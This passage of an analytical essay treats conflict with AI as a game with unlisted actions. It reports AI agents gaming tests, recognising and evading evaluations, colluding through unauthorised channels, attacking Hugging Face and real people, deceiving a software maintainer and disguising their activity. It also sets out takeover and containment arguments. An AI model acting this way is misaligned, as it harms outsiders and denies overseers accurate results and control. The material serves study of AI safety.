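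The result gives the larger-game objection some support. Suppose that a player repeats a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, that the opponent has ten actions missing from the player's table, and that the player understands an action after seeing it once. In each round the player uses the best mix against the actions seen so far. If the opponent uses one of those, the player averages at least the value of the larger game, because removing some of the opponent's actions can't lower the game's value to the player. If the opponent uses a new one, the player falls short of that value by at most 2 points. This can happen only ten times, so the total shortfall is at most 20 points, or 0.02 points a round over a thousand rounds.

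In a long contest with small stakes, the player can come close to the larger game's value on average without knowing the larger game at the start. Most ordinary games are like this, which may be why unlisted actions seem a minor worry to people who think mainly of games.

The calculation fails if a single surprise can end the contest. If each new action has a 20% chance of doing so, the player has about an 11% chance of surviving all ten. Discovery protects only players who can still use what they have discovered. The principal in Schipper's example loses one payoff and can delegate more carefully afterwards, but France could not fight the campaign of May 1940 again with the Ardennes included in its table.

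Schipper also assumes that players are impatient, so each maximises the payoff from the current game and ignores later ones. This keeps the analysis manageable, but it excludes patient opponents. A patient agent might do honest work for years and take the third action only when the principal delegated something valuable. The number of surprises would be the same, but the agent would time each one to do the most harm.

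A self-confirming game does not have to be complete either. Schipper notes that the players may settle into a game that they still understand differently. Suppose the agent had a fourth action that the principal was also unaware of. Once she stops delegating, he can't use it, so she can't see it. Nothing she observed would contradict her picture of the game, but it would still be wrong, and she might discover this only if circumstances forced her to delegate again.

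### An entry for "something else"

A player may also suspect that the list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. Schipper treats this awareness of one's own unawareness as an extension of the main analysis. The simplest way to represent it is to add a "something else" column to the table.

Such a column is useful if the player knows roughly what would go in it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player thinks the opponent has the well with probability h. The uniform mix loses an average of ⅓ a round to an opponent with the well and nothing to one without it, so it loses h/3 overall. The mix designed for the well loses 1/9 to an opponent who makes the best reply, with or without the well. The player should therefore keep the uniform mix if h is below ⅓ and switch if it is above. No other mix does better. This is an ordinary Bayesian game, and the player can guarantee its value on average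 but no more.

Now suppose the player has no idea what the new gesture would do. A strictly cautious player assumes the worst possible payoff, −1, in every row of that gesture's column. Every mix then guarantees exactly −1, so the minimax guarantee no longer gives any reason to prefer one mix to another.

Giving the column a probability avoids this problem. Let e be the chance that the opponent does something unlisted, and L the worst payoff that could result. A player who uses the best mix for the listed actions, with value v, averages at least

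(1 − e)v + eL.

Kovach and colleagues describe a similar formula in Vane's work, which reduces a plan's expected payoff according to the player's fear of being outguessed. In rock-paper-scissors, v is 0 and L is −1, so a 5% chance of something else lowers the floor to −0.05. If L were −1,000, the floor would be −50. The best mix is the same in both cases because the last term doesn't depend on the mix. Adding the entry therefore lowers the player's estimate of the contest but doesn't help them choose between rock and paper.

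The entry can help with other decisions. Suppose a side can either fight, which is worth 0 against every listed action and −20 against something else, or settle, which is always worth −1. Fighting is worth −20e on average, so settling is better once e exceeds 5%. The entry can also justify keeping a reserve. An army held back from the front can be sent to the Ardennes even if nobody had listed the Ardennes, whereas forces committed to two expected routes may be too far away. Such measures make L less bad without requiring the weaker side to guess what the surprise will be.

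Both numbers are hard to obtain. A side could estimate e from how often opponents have surprised it, but the estimate will probably be too low if those opponents were less capable. Behaviour that looks irrational may be a better warning. Kovach and colleagues explain that a player can think an opponent's decision is irrational when it makes sense in the game the opponent sees. A general who sees the enemy pass up an obvious advantage has some reason to ask whether his own table leaves out one of the enemy's options.

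The worst payoff, L, is easier to control than to estimate. Someone who plays rock-paper-scissors for one dollar can lose only that dollar, however many gestures the opponent invents. This guarantee doesn't depend on a list of possible actions, so it still holds after discoveries that would invalidate a mixed strategy's guarantee. But it does assume that the stake stays at one dollar, and an opponent who is willing to take the player's wallet could take more.

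## What AI systems have done outside the expected rules

People who set tasks for AI systems are like a planner drawing up a payoff matrix. They have certain actions in mind, score each result, and may learn only afterwards that their list of actions was incomplete. Specification gaming means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers have recorded many examples, which bear on the second argument's claim that capable agents find actions nobody listed. In most of these examples, however, the system faces a test rather than an opponent who can respond.

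### A five-in-a-row contest in 1997

An early example involving opponents comes from 1997, when Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI course at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row, a form of noughts and crosses, on an infinite board. Most students entered programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was produced by artificial evolution, in which a computer repeatedly keeps the best-scoring candidates and varies them at random. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that this program won many games by making a move extremely far from the rest of play. When the other programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, they ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

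The distant mark was worthless as a move in five-in-a-row, but it was arguably legal because the board had no edge. The students had considered positions on the board but not the computers that kept track of them. Choosing squares by a perfect mixed strategy would not have helped, because a program that crashes loses wherever it meant to play next. But the trick was easy to counter. A program that stored only the occupied squares would have survived, and the distant mark would then have wasted a turn.

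The evolutionary process found the move by trying many variants and keeping those that won. A wide search with reliable feedback was enough, and the winning program didn't need to understand memory or crashes.

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 such stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how common they are. In another story, a program meant to repair faulty software changed the payoffs by deleting the files containing the correct answers. The scoring software then gave every candidate perfect marks.

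Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Because the test always used the same inputs, the organisms evolved to recognise it and stop copying while it lasted. Ofria then varied the inputs so that the test resembled their normal environment. The organisms began to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so a fast organism might, for example, have an even chance of passing.

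The organisms had evolved a mixed strategy that protected them for a while against Ofria, a far more capable opponent. He then abandoned the separate test. Instead, he tracked copying rates down each line of descent and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors, so the organisms' randomness no longer protected them.

### Eight settings for specification gaming

Most current research concerns language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write programs and operate software. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score highly by doing something its developers or users would not want.

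| Setting | What the researchers counted as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding the link to a rating form more often from hostile customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than a similar email about another product |
| Sales | Reaching a quota by recording invalid sales |
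| Easy programming problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong answer |
| Hard programming problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, revealed score | Giving a wrong answer after learning that it will score highest |
| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action because it carries a high reward |

In the customer service and email settings, the measure is the difference between two rates. For example, a model that withholds the link from 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones would score 20%. Subtracting the second rate keeps ordinary forgetfulness from counting as gaming. In the other settings, the measure is the share of attempts in which the model games the task.

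Every model the researchers tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, had the lowest. Newer models have replaced all three.

To find out where the behaviour comes from, the researchers compared four pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after reasoning training. In this training, a model writes out its reasoning as it works on problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to a high score. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These increases are relative, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13.2% and 27%. The rate rose least in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models. Rates rose by an average of 301% in the programming and data-entry settings and by 43% in the rest, possibly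 because reasoning training relies heavily on programming problems.

Part of the increase may be due to greater ability. Before reasoning training, the models had trouble progressing in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and a model that can't get far enough into a task can't game it. But the researchers kept the unintended routes easy so that they could compare models of different strengths. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a model will take such a route than of whether it can find a difficult one.

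They also varied reasoning effort, meaning how much a model may write out before it answers. All the models they tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the effect was weak. In three of the six cases the margins of error overlapped, and every model had at least one setting where more effort went with less gaming. The Claude models gamed at or near their highest rates when they did no written reasoning. Longer deliberation can apparently lead a model to notice a loophole or to decide against using it.

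In some of these settings, it is debatable what the user wants. If a programmer supplies a faulty test and asks for code that passes every test, code written to pass the faulty test is, on one reading, what they asked for. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that their settings may be ambiguous, but point out that in most of the settings at least one model had a low rate of unintended behaviour, which suggests that it was possible to tell what was intended.

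When the researchers told the models not to use a specific exploit, every model used it less often except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, gaming almost disappeared. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice because nobody would know every exploit in advance. A list of prohibitions can therefore be incomplete, just as a list of an opponent's actions can.

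### Cheating in two-player games

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to a conflict between two sides. They planted loopholes in 21 text games, eight of them for two players, and automatically recorded whether a model used them. In the two-player games, a model could read a file containing its opponent's instructions, or add text to what its opponent saw on each turn. The first loophole changes the information in the game, while the second lets a player interfere with the opponent's decisions instead of replying to them.

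Twelve models were tested in runs of three games in a row. On average, they read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% of runs and added text in 3.8%. GLM-5.1 read the instructions in 60% of its runs, while five models never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro added text in 31.4% of its runs, and no other model did so in more than 5.7%.

In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues told models that their opponent was very weak, very capable or at the cutting edge. The description hardly affected how often they cheated. But in three single-player puzzles, most models used loopholes more often as the puzzles became harder. Similarly, the weaker side in the Colonel Blotto models adds battlefields once it expects little from the existing ones. A model that had cheated once in a series of games was also very likely to cheat again.

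The researchers planted the loopholes themselves, so their results show how often models take a readily available unlisted action, which is easier than inventing one. The experiments also don't show what happens when an opponent discovers the cheating and changes its own play.

### A measurement that depends on cheating

METR is an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI systems. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. A model with a time horizon of ten hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends almost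 entirely on how METR scores attempts that involve cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures. Excluding them makes the estimate very uncertain because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect it. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

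The highest figure is more than twenty times the lowest, though both come from the same attempts. The lowest measures the model's performance in the game that METR designed, and the highest measures its performance in a larger game where exploiting the test is a legitimate move. A planner who knew only the lowest figure could badly underestimate how often the model would get the result it aimed for. But the highest figure doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol could do 270 hours of skilled work, because most real work has no hidden answer to extract. METR judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

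The cheating rate may also depend on METR's own choices, since METR believes prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect it. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the published account, though METR reports the review did not change its conclusions.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In both incidents below, AI agents left the test and acted against outsiders. An agent here is a running copy of a model that can use software tools and work through many steps unattended.

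On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began a large test of its models' computer security skills, in which each agent was supposed to work alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass without solving their tasks.

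The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. The design of the test helped to cause this, because many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake. When every permitted action is certain to fail, an action outside the expected rules looks better even if it is unlikely to work, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents whose tasks can be solved.

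The agents also misunderstood the game. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers that the scoring required, but they expected a further check on how they had obtained them. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not included that check, and the agents could have passed straight away. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected. An agent that goes outside the rules can misjudge a contest as badly as its opponent does, although in this case a third party suffered much of the harm from the mistake.

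Together, the agents achieved several things that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have managed alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The test's designers had meant to prevent this kind of cooperation. A planner who expected isolated agents would have been wrong about who the players were.

Hugging Face responded by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. The investigation covered little of the contest between the two sides because its agreed scope excluded safeguards and the extent of the damage. It also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and did much of the analysis with AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In a shorter account under the same title, Greenblatt (2026)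 adds that the main model involved was internal and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

Later that month, agents in a British government test also took action against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

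That leaves such actions in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are poor estimates of how often either model would behave this way, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

None of the agents broke out of the test environment. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, as it usually did when testing the limits of a model's ability. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary. AISI had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The French planners who dismissed the Ardennes had likewise considered a risk and ruled it out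 for reasons that later stopped being true.

Faulty instructions played a part here too, in some runs leading the agent to conclude wrongly that no solution existed within the limits of the exercise. But AISI found the same kind of behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation. It is unclear when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and whether they sometimes took the outside world for part of the exercise.

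In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting a harmful change. When someone challenged the agent in public, it tried to make its earlier activity look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. This is one of the few cases in which an AI system dealt with a person who could respond. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

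According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), a second independent tester reported similar incidents on the day AISI published its account. These cases show that agents do not reliably stay within the limits of a task. There are too few cases, and the conditions were too unusual, to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

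### Whether more capable models do it more

Capability alone does not explain how often models game their tasks. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 were both leading models of 2025, yet they were at opposite ends of the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of its tasks and never used an exploit. GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, completed 79.5% and used one in 0.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, at 13.9%.

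*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate of gaming with the 0.6% rate of DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek trained it. The survey treats this comparison as suggestive evidence about one family of models, and does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between unrelated models. Training that improves a model's reasoning seems able to increase gaming, but a developer's other choices can evidently outweigh that effect.

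One study, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), even found that stronger models game tests less. The researchers gave AI agents 30 programming projects, ranging from a small data-reading tool to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately, but not a second set, which checked whether the features worked together. The researchers measured gaming as the difference between the two pass rates. Almost every agent did well on the visible tests, and the difference was smaller for stronger models but never zero.

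This measure also captures honest failures. A weak model that tries to build a working program but connects the features incorrectly will show the same kind of gap as one that memorises the visible tests. The result may therefore partly reflect stronger models being better programmers. The gap also grew with the size of the project. The smallest gap among the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Stronger models are likely to receive larger projects, so improvements on tasks of a fixed size may not carry over to the work people give them.

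Tests of newer models show the same wide differences between developers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a benchmark by the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had 39%, while Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. The security company Gray Swan got different figures using its own 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and that Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself.

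The results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the two sets of figures measure different things, and *EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling such rates. Still, OpenAI's position has changed a great deal. METR found an unusually high rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, and a later OpenAI model came first in Gray Swan's comparison. If the improvement is real, a developer can make its models more capable and less likely to game their tasks at the same time.

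METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, likewise told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade the systems that monitor them. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model misbehaves less or that it has learned to avoid detection, and METR thinks that telling which is true would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

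Even a truly low rate measures what a model tends to do, whereas the second argument's premise is about what a capable agent can do. A model that never cheats in 25 scenarios may have failed to find the loopholes, or it may have found them and not used them. Only in the first case would its opponent have any reason to think that the model could not act outside the list of actions.

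## Whether conflict with advanced AI would resemble a fixed game

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks planners should not expect such a system to keep to a fixed list of actions. He gave his reasons in a series of short articles for Arbital, an online reference work. One of them, *Logical game*, distinguishes logical chess from real-world chess. The universe of logical chess contains only a board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug them or rearrange the pieces while they aren't looking.

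Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists twelve ways to win a real-world game of chess, from offering the opponent candy to sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A domain is rich if people can't search through all its best strategies and can't easily prove that a given outcome is out of reach. Logical tic-tac-toe is the clearest example of a domain that isn't rich. Real-world tic-tac-toe has players with bodies and bank accounts, which makes it richer than logical Go, even though Go is a far harder game.

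An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its options in mind. This is usually because the agent is more intelligent than they are. As Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains, anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it did by making those moves. But a less competent agent can also be unpredictable if it searches among strategies that people find hard to consider, like the program that crashed its rivals at five-in-a-row.

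Tic-tac-toe is an exception because even a perfect player, however intelligent, can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital adds that this stops being true if the player is a machine that can turn some of its transistors into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The radio has a precedent in an experiment where an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to produce a circuit that generated a timing signal but produced a radio instead.

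Yudkowsky proposed, as a working figure, giving every superintelligence at least a one in three chance of being cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are no more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether mathematical statements are provable from the standard axioms of set theory. He did not derive the figure, and he marked the article as unfinished. A one in three chance is enough to undermine a guarantee, but it leaves up to a two in three chance that people could survey everything the system might do.

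### Solutions that people would not recognise

In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a winning option even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might think of running river water through it. A sketch of an air conditioner would not strike them as a better idea, because they would not know the facts that explain why it works, such as how a gas's pressure relates to its temperature and that electricity can drive a compressor.

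This is worse for a planner than an action missing from the table. A rock-paper-scissors player who has seen the well but believes it loses to everything will add a column for it with the wrong payoffs. They will then keep the uniform mix and lose an average of ⅓ per round, as if they had never heard of the well.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that nobody can give direct examples of options that humans could not have dreamed of, so he relies on an analogy in which ants try to align humans with the interests of ants. The air conditioner is also an analogy, and it supports only part of the argument. It shows that a much better solution existed which nobody at the time could have recognised. But the people who eventually built air conditioners were no more intelligent by nature than people in the eleventh century. They had the results of several hundred years of experiments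 and an industry that could make compressors. The example therefore gives little evidence about how quickly a more intelligent thinker could have found the same solution alone.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that by default people would lose control of a superhuman AI. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, the sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", answers questions such as how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone and whether it would need a long time to gain a decisive technological advantage. The book also tells a detailed story of an AI takeover. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten notes that the story is only an example, because nobody can know how events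 would go. That is consistent with the Arbital articles, since an agent would not be uncontainable if people could write down its winning plan in advance.

Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on what they call the gap between before and after, in a passage that Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote and dispute in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. In their account, an AI before the gap is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, while an AI after it would succeed if it tried. People can test their safety methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work on the first try after it. They are describing a contest that a single surprise could end before people could learn from it.

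### A superintelligence without its chess pieces

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes the opposite view in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay for his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective. He assumes for the sake of argument that an AI is a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem humans work on. The best chess players could at most hope to draw with it, he says, but even an unpractised player like him could easily beat it if it had only its king and pawns. In the strategy game StarCraft, where both sides build bases and armies at the same time, he thinks great human players would probably win consistently if the superintelligence had to start 30 seconds late.

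He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent has to defeat every nation without dying. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Intelligence is only one of the things that decide a contest, and others include resources, position and time.
2. When the others are unequal enough, no available strategy wins, so extra intelligence makes no difference.
3. A lone superintelligence that attacked humanity would start from a position as unequal as that.
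4. Therefore it would lose, however intelligent it was.

The first two premises are correct. No choice of hiding place helps against a searcher who can check them all. But it can be hard to tell whether a position is as hopeless as it looks. Chess is a good way to test this, because people can remove pieces and see what happens.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, the blogger titotal reports playing against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He estimated his rating at about 1100, far below a master's 2200. When Stockfish played without its queen, he won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Exchanges increased his relative advantage. By the usual count, he started with 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage, and once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, a 50% advantage. When Stockfish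 was missing only a rook, he lost about twenty games before his first draw and needed roughly thirty more for a win.

Stockfish's programmers had not designed it to play without a queen. Developers have since adapted versions of another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces, and these do far better. By December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human had to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against a version without a queen. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that a version missing a knight beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14 points to 2.

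In a harder test, the program started without its queen and its opponent started without one knight. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots on his home computers, offered 300 dollars to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over thirty games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast chess players in the world, won 20 to 14.

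More time helped the humans a great deal. Without a rook, the program won 39 fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, drew 11 and lost 9. In Jerusalem, where each player it faced had ninety minutes plus thirty seconds a move, it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, against opponents whose ratings averaged only 2166. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that the program's results in the two formats differ by about 600 rating points. A player rated that far below an opponent normally scores about 3%. The five human winners in Jerusalem all simplified the position and played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by the website that hosted the games.

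These results weaken the use of handicaps as evidence that a superintelligence would lose. A missing queen looked decisive against one program but much less so against another that had learned to play without it. However, the results do not undermine Hoel's own example of a king and pawns. The program's wins also all came from legal moves, so the experiments measure what capability can do in a fixed game, not what it could gain by changing the game. titotal thinks that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side in the real world. But he adds that if people discovered a rogue AI early, its disadvantage in resources could be far larger than a missing queen.

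### The Kobayashi Maru

Hoel calls conquering the world a Kobayashi Maru, after a training exercise in *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan* (1982). A cadet commanding a simulated starship receives a distress call from a civilian ship, the Kobayashi Maru, and an overwhelming enemy force attacks if the cadet tries to rescue it. The exercise has no winning strategy because its purpose is to test the cadet's character. Hoel uses it to argue that some situations cannot be won, no matter how smart the player is.

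In the film, however, James Kirk passed the test by reprogramming the simulation so that the rescue was possible. The exercise was unwinnable only for cadets who kept to the actions its designers had in mind. The Kobayashi Maru is therefore a strange choice to illustrate the limits of intelligence. Computer security teachers have used it for the opposite purpose, to train students to look for ways around the rules.

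Hoel can still reply that Kirk was lucky to face an obstacle he could change. Software made the enemy ships invincible, and someone with access to the computer could rewrite it. A captain who met the same ships in a real battle would have nothing to reprogram. Kirk also needed three attempts, and survived the first two because the explosions were simulated. So whether someone can escape a no-win scenario depends on what makes it unwinnable. A clever person may be able to change a convention or a line of code, but can't overcome a shortage of ships or fuel without finding more.

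### Shortcuts, and the time it takes to find them

Hoel and Yudkowsky draw opposite conclusions from the complexity of the world. Yudkowsky thinks richer domains contain more options that people have missed. Hoel thinks complexity makes intelligence matter less, because noise grows, predictions fail and the result depends on each side's numbers. He asks how an agent could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. A commenter on Hoel's essay replied that a plan that works in any weather doesn't require predicting it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a forecast. Chaos defeats plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions, but other plans may survive it.

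Hoel also denies that every hard problem has a much more efficient solution that someone clever enough could find. He mentions P ≠ NP, the unproven but widely held belief that for some problems checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Even if that belief is true, many particular cases could have shortcuts, and an attacker doesn't need a shortcut for every problem. Suppose there are a hundred routes to some harmful goal and each has a 1% chance of containing a shortcut. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one route has a shortcut is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the same physical obstacle affects all the routes, so that either all of them have a shortcut or none does, the probability could be as low as 1%.

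There are good reasons to think that some outcomes have no shortcut. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, which people can rule out for any agent because the rules of chemistry are known so precisely. Faster-than-light travel is harder to rule out. If it were possible, somebody from another star would probably have reached Earth by now, so the absence of visitors is weak evidence against it. Shortcuts are hardest to rule out in human psychology, because people understand it poorly and past ways of manipulating it have often come as a surprise. A claim about what a superintelligence could do therefore needs to specify the domain.

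Even if a useful action exists, finding it may take experiments. Hoel argues that no amount of intelligence can solve a problem without sufficient data, and that an AI which thinks a hundred times faster than a person still plays StarCraft at the same speed. Suppose a project takes T days of thought and W days of waiting for results, and a faster thinker needs only T/s days for the first part. The total is then

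T/s + W.

If a project needs 100 days of thought and 100 days of waiting, an agent that thinks a hundred times faster finishes it in 101 days instead of 200. If it needs 99 days of thought and one day of waiting, the agent finishes in about two days instead of 100. Growing cells in a laboratory is closer to the first case. Looking for flaws in a program is closer to the second, because an attacker can run a private copy and test it thousands of times without anyone noticing.

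A better thinker may also need fewer experiments, which lowers W. One of titotal's readers argued that an AI trained on most of the world's written information starts with a large advantage in knowledge as well as intelligence. Much of the data a plan requires may already be published. How much further such an agent could get without new experiments is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between software, where a mistake wastes a few seconds, and weapons, where parts have to be delivered.

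### Keeping a contest closed

The most direct way to try to make a conflict with an AI more like logical chess is to limit what the system can affect. *Strong uncontainability* discusses whether any restriction on a system's inputs and outputs could put human psychology out of its reach and leave it only a few uninteresting options. The paper doesn't settle this question, or even how confident people could reasonably be in the best possible arrangement, for which it gives 20% and 80% as examples.

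The number of possible actions can grow quickly even when a system can only answer yes or no. A person can think through the consequences of both answers to a single question, but ten answers make 1,024 possible sequences, and a hundred make more than 10³⁰. To keep the game fixed, people would have to limit the total number of answers or check each one by a method that the system can't influence. Mathematical proofs allow this, since a short program can verify a proof without anyone reading it. The system could still withhold a proof, but it would have no opportunity to persuade anybody.

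However, a machine confined to proofs can't run a company or negotiate a contract, and those are the uses people will pay for. The British institute whose agents acted against outsiders in July 2026 had deliberately given the agents internet access. Each new channel to the outside world makes a system more useful and lets it affect more things, so the pressure to move beyond a fixed game comes largely from the system's owners.

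Enforced rules can also keep players from acting outside the game. Chess players rarely drug each other, partly because the police would get involved. But enforcement depends on a referee who can detect violations and can't be corrupted. Detection was the difficulty with the robot hand, and Yudkowsky's list of ways to win at chess includes bribing the referees.

Physical limits hold without anyone enforcing them. An AI can't run without computers and electricity, however persuasive it is. As titotal puts it, it is hard to outthink a missile that is approaching one's server farm at 800 kilometres an hour. The missile would cover 100 kilometres in seven and a half minutes, which gives an AI very little time to move its equipment. That may be enough time for the AI to send a copy of itself elsewhere, though, so the limit protects people only if they know where all the computers are.

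### How people could change the game

People can also act in ways that an AI's model of the contest doesn't include. They can disconnect it, deny it the money and hardware it needs, or join forces with former rivals. Hugging Face could cut off the agents that attacked it in July 2026 without understanding everything they had done. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that people can control might, with their help, defeat a much more intelligent one that they can't control.

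Hoel relied on the size of this advantage when he described the superintelligence as a lone agent. He later gave up much of that premise. In *I am Bing, and I am evil*, written in 2023 after Microsoft released an erratic chatbot, he pointed out that an escaped AI could copy itself about a million times, and that "every individual AI is an army waiting to happen". Running all the copies at once would take a million times as much computing power, and people could attack that supply. But humanity would no longer be facing a single agent. Hoel called for mass activism to restrict AI rather than concluding that people were bound to lose, and he cited nuclear weapons and climate change as threats that collective action had at least reduced.

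Withdrawal works only if people know they are in a conflict. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argued that a clever agent with few resources would cooperate, make alliances, hide and gather resources in secret rather than start a war with humanity. A chess player missing a queen can do none of these things. A reader of Hoel's essay thought it more likely that people would hand over their decisions to AI systems because the systems made better ones. In that case, humanity would have given away its initial advantage in resources before any conflict began.

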